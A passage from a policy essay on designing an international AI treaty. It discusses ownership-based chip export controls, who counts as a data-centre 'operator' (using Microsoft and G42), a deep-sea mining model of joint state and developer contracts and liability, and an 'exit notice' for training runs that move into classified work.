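Chip rules can still end up depending on ownership, because somebody has to decide who may buy the chips. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced new controls meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in third countries. Exporters need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Two identical data centres in Malaysia could therefore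 face different rules if only one has an owner based in the United States.

A treaty could avoid this by counting chips without deciding who gets them. Beijing might still suspect, with some reason, that a registry would help Washington enforce its export controls. The United States would worry in turn that if China's government can influence a chip manufacturer, it might keep some chips out of the registry. State control of the manufacturer would then matter, rather than state control of the AI developer.

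The treaty would also have to define "operator". At the G42 data centres where Microsoft runs its own cloud, G42 can let inspectors into the building, but Microsoft may hold the records they need. If a rule named only one of the two companies, inspectors would get access to the building or the records, but not both.

### State and developer both sign

Deep-sea mining is a working example of a system that requires separate commitments from the enterprise and the state. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, an enterprise that wants to explore the international seabed signs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, and a member state sponsors it. The contract requirement applies both to China Minmetals, which China owns and sponsors, and to Nauru Ocean Resources, which Nauru sponsors but a Canadian company owns.

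In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that a state sponsoring a contractor is liable only if it fails in its own duties, such as supervision, and damage results. If the state has fulfilled its duties and the contractor cannot pay for the damage it causes, the victims may get nothing. The chamber recognised this gap and suggested a trust fund to cover it.

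A company may also look for a government outside the system. In 2025 the parent of Nauru Ocean Resources applied through an American subsidiary to mine the deep seabed under the law of the United States, which has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. An AI developer that disliked its contract with an international agency could try something similar, although moving a large laboratory and its chips would be harder than filing an application.

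Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42 shows how a contract can bind a developer with close ties to a state. The two companies made a binding agreement on security and responsible AI in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. They called it an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, although the companies, not the governments, made the promises. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Reuters that Microsoft could seek financial penalties from G42 through arbitration in London. It would not have to rely on courts in the UAE, where G42's chairman is one of the most powerful officials.

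Microsoft's agreement with G42 provides useful leverage over a company that other governments might struggle to sue. But Microsoft is also a shareholder in G42, so it may be slow to bring a claim that would damage the partnership. The full agreement is not public, and a third country that suspected a breach could not enforce it. In an AI treaty, the developer would have to sign the contract with the international agency, which has no investment to protect.

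When a laboratory and government officials both sign, it can be harder to establish who is to blame for a breach. The laboratory could say that officials ordered it to stay silent, and the officials could say that the laboratory misled them. The treaty could make each liable for the whole breach and let them divide the cost afterwards. Governments may resist this rule for private companies, as the limited liability of states that sponsor seabed mining suggests.

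The developer's signature would add little at Humain, because the crown prince would in effect be signing for both the state and the company. But an American laboratory could cite its contract if officials asked it to hide a training run, and its government would already have agreed in the treaty to respect that contract.

In the test case, the contract could require an *exit notice* whenever a project moves into classified work. Before the ministry took over on day 43, the laboratory would tell the agency the date, the number of chips involved and the 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations already performed. It would not describe the model's purpose. The state would have to permit the notice and send a matching one.

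The agency would then know that a model was close to the limit and that 100,000 chips could still be training it. It could ask the state to show, under managed access, that training had stopped in time. If neither notice arrived and the run was later discovered, the laboratory would have broken its contract and the state would have broken its treaty obligation. The agency could hold both responsible without deciding which of them had been in control.
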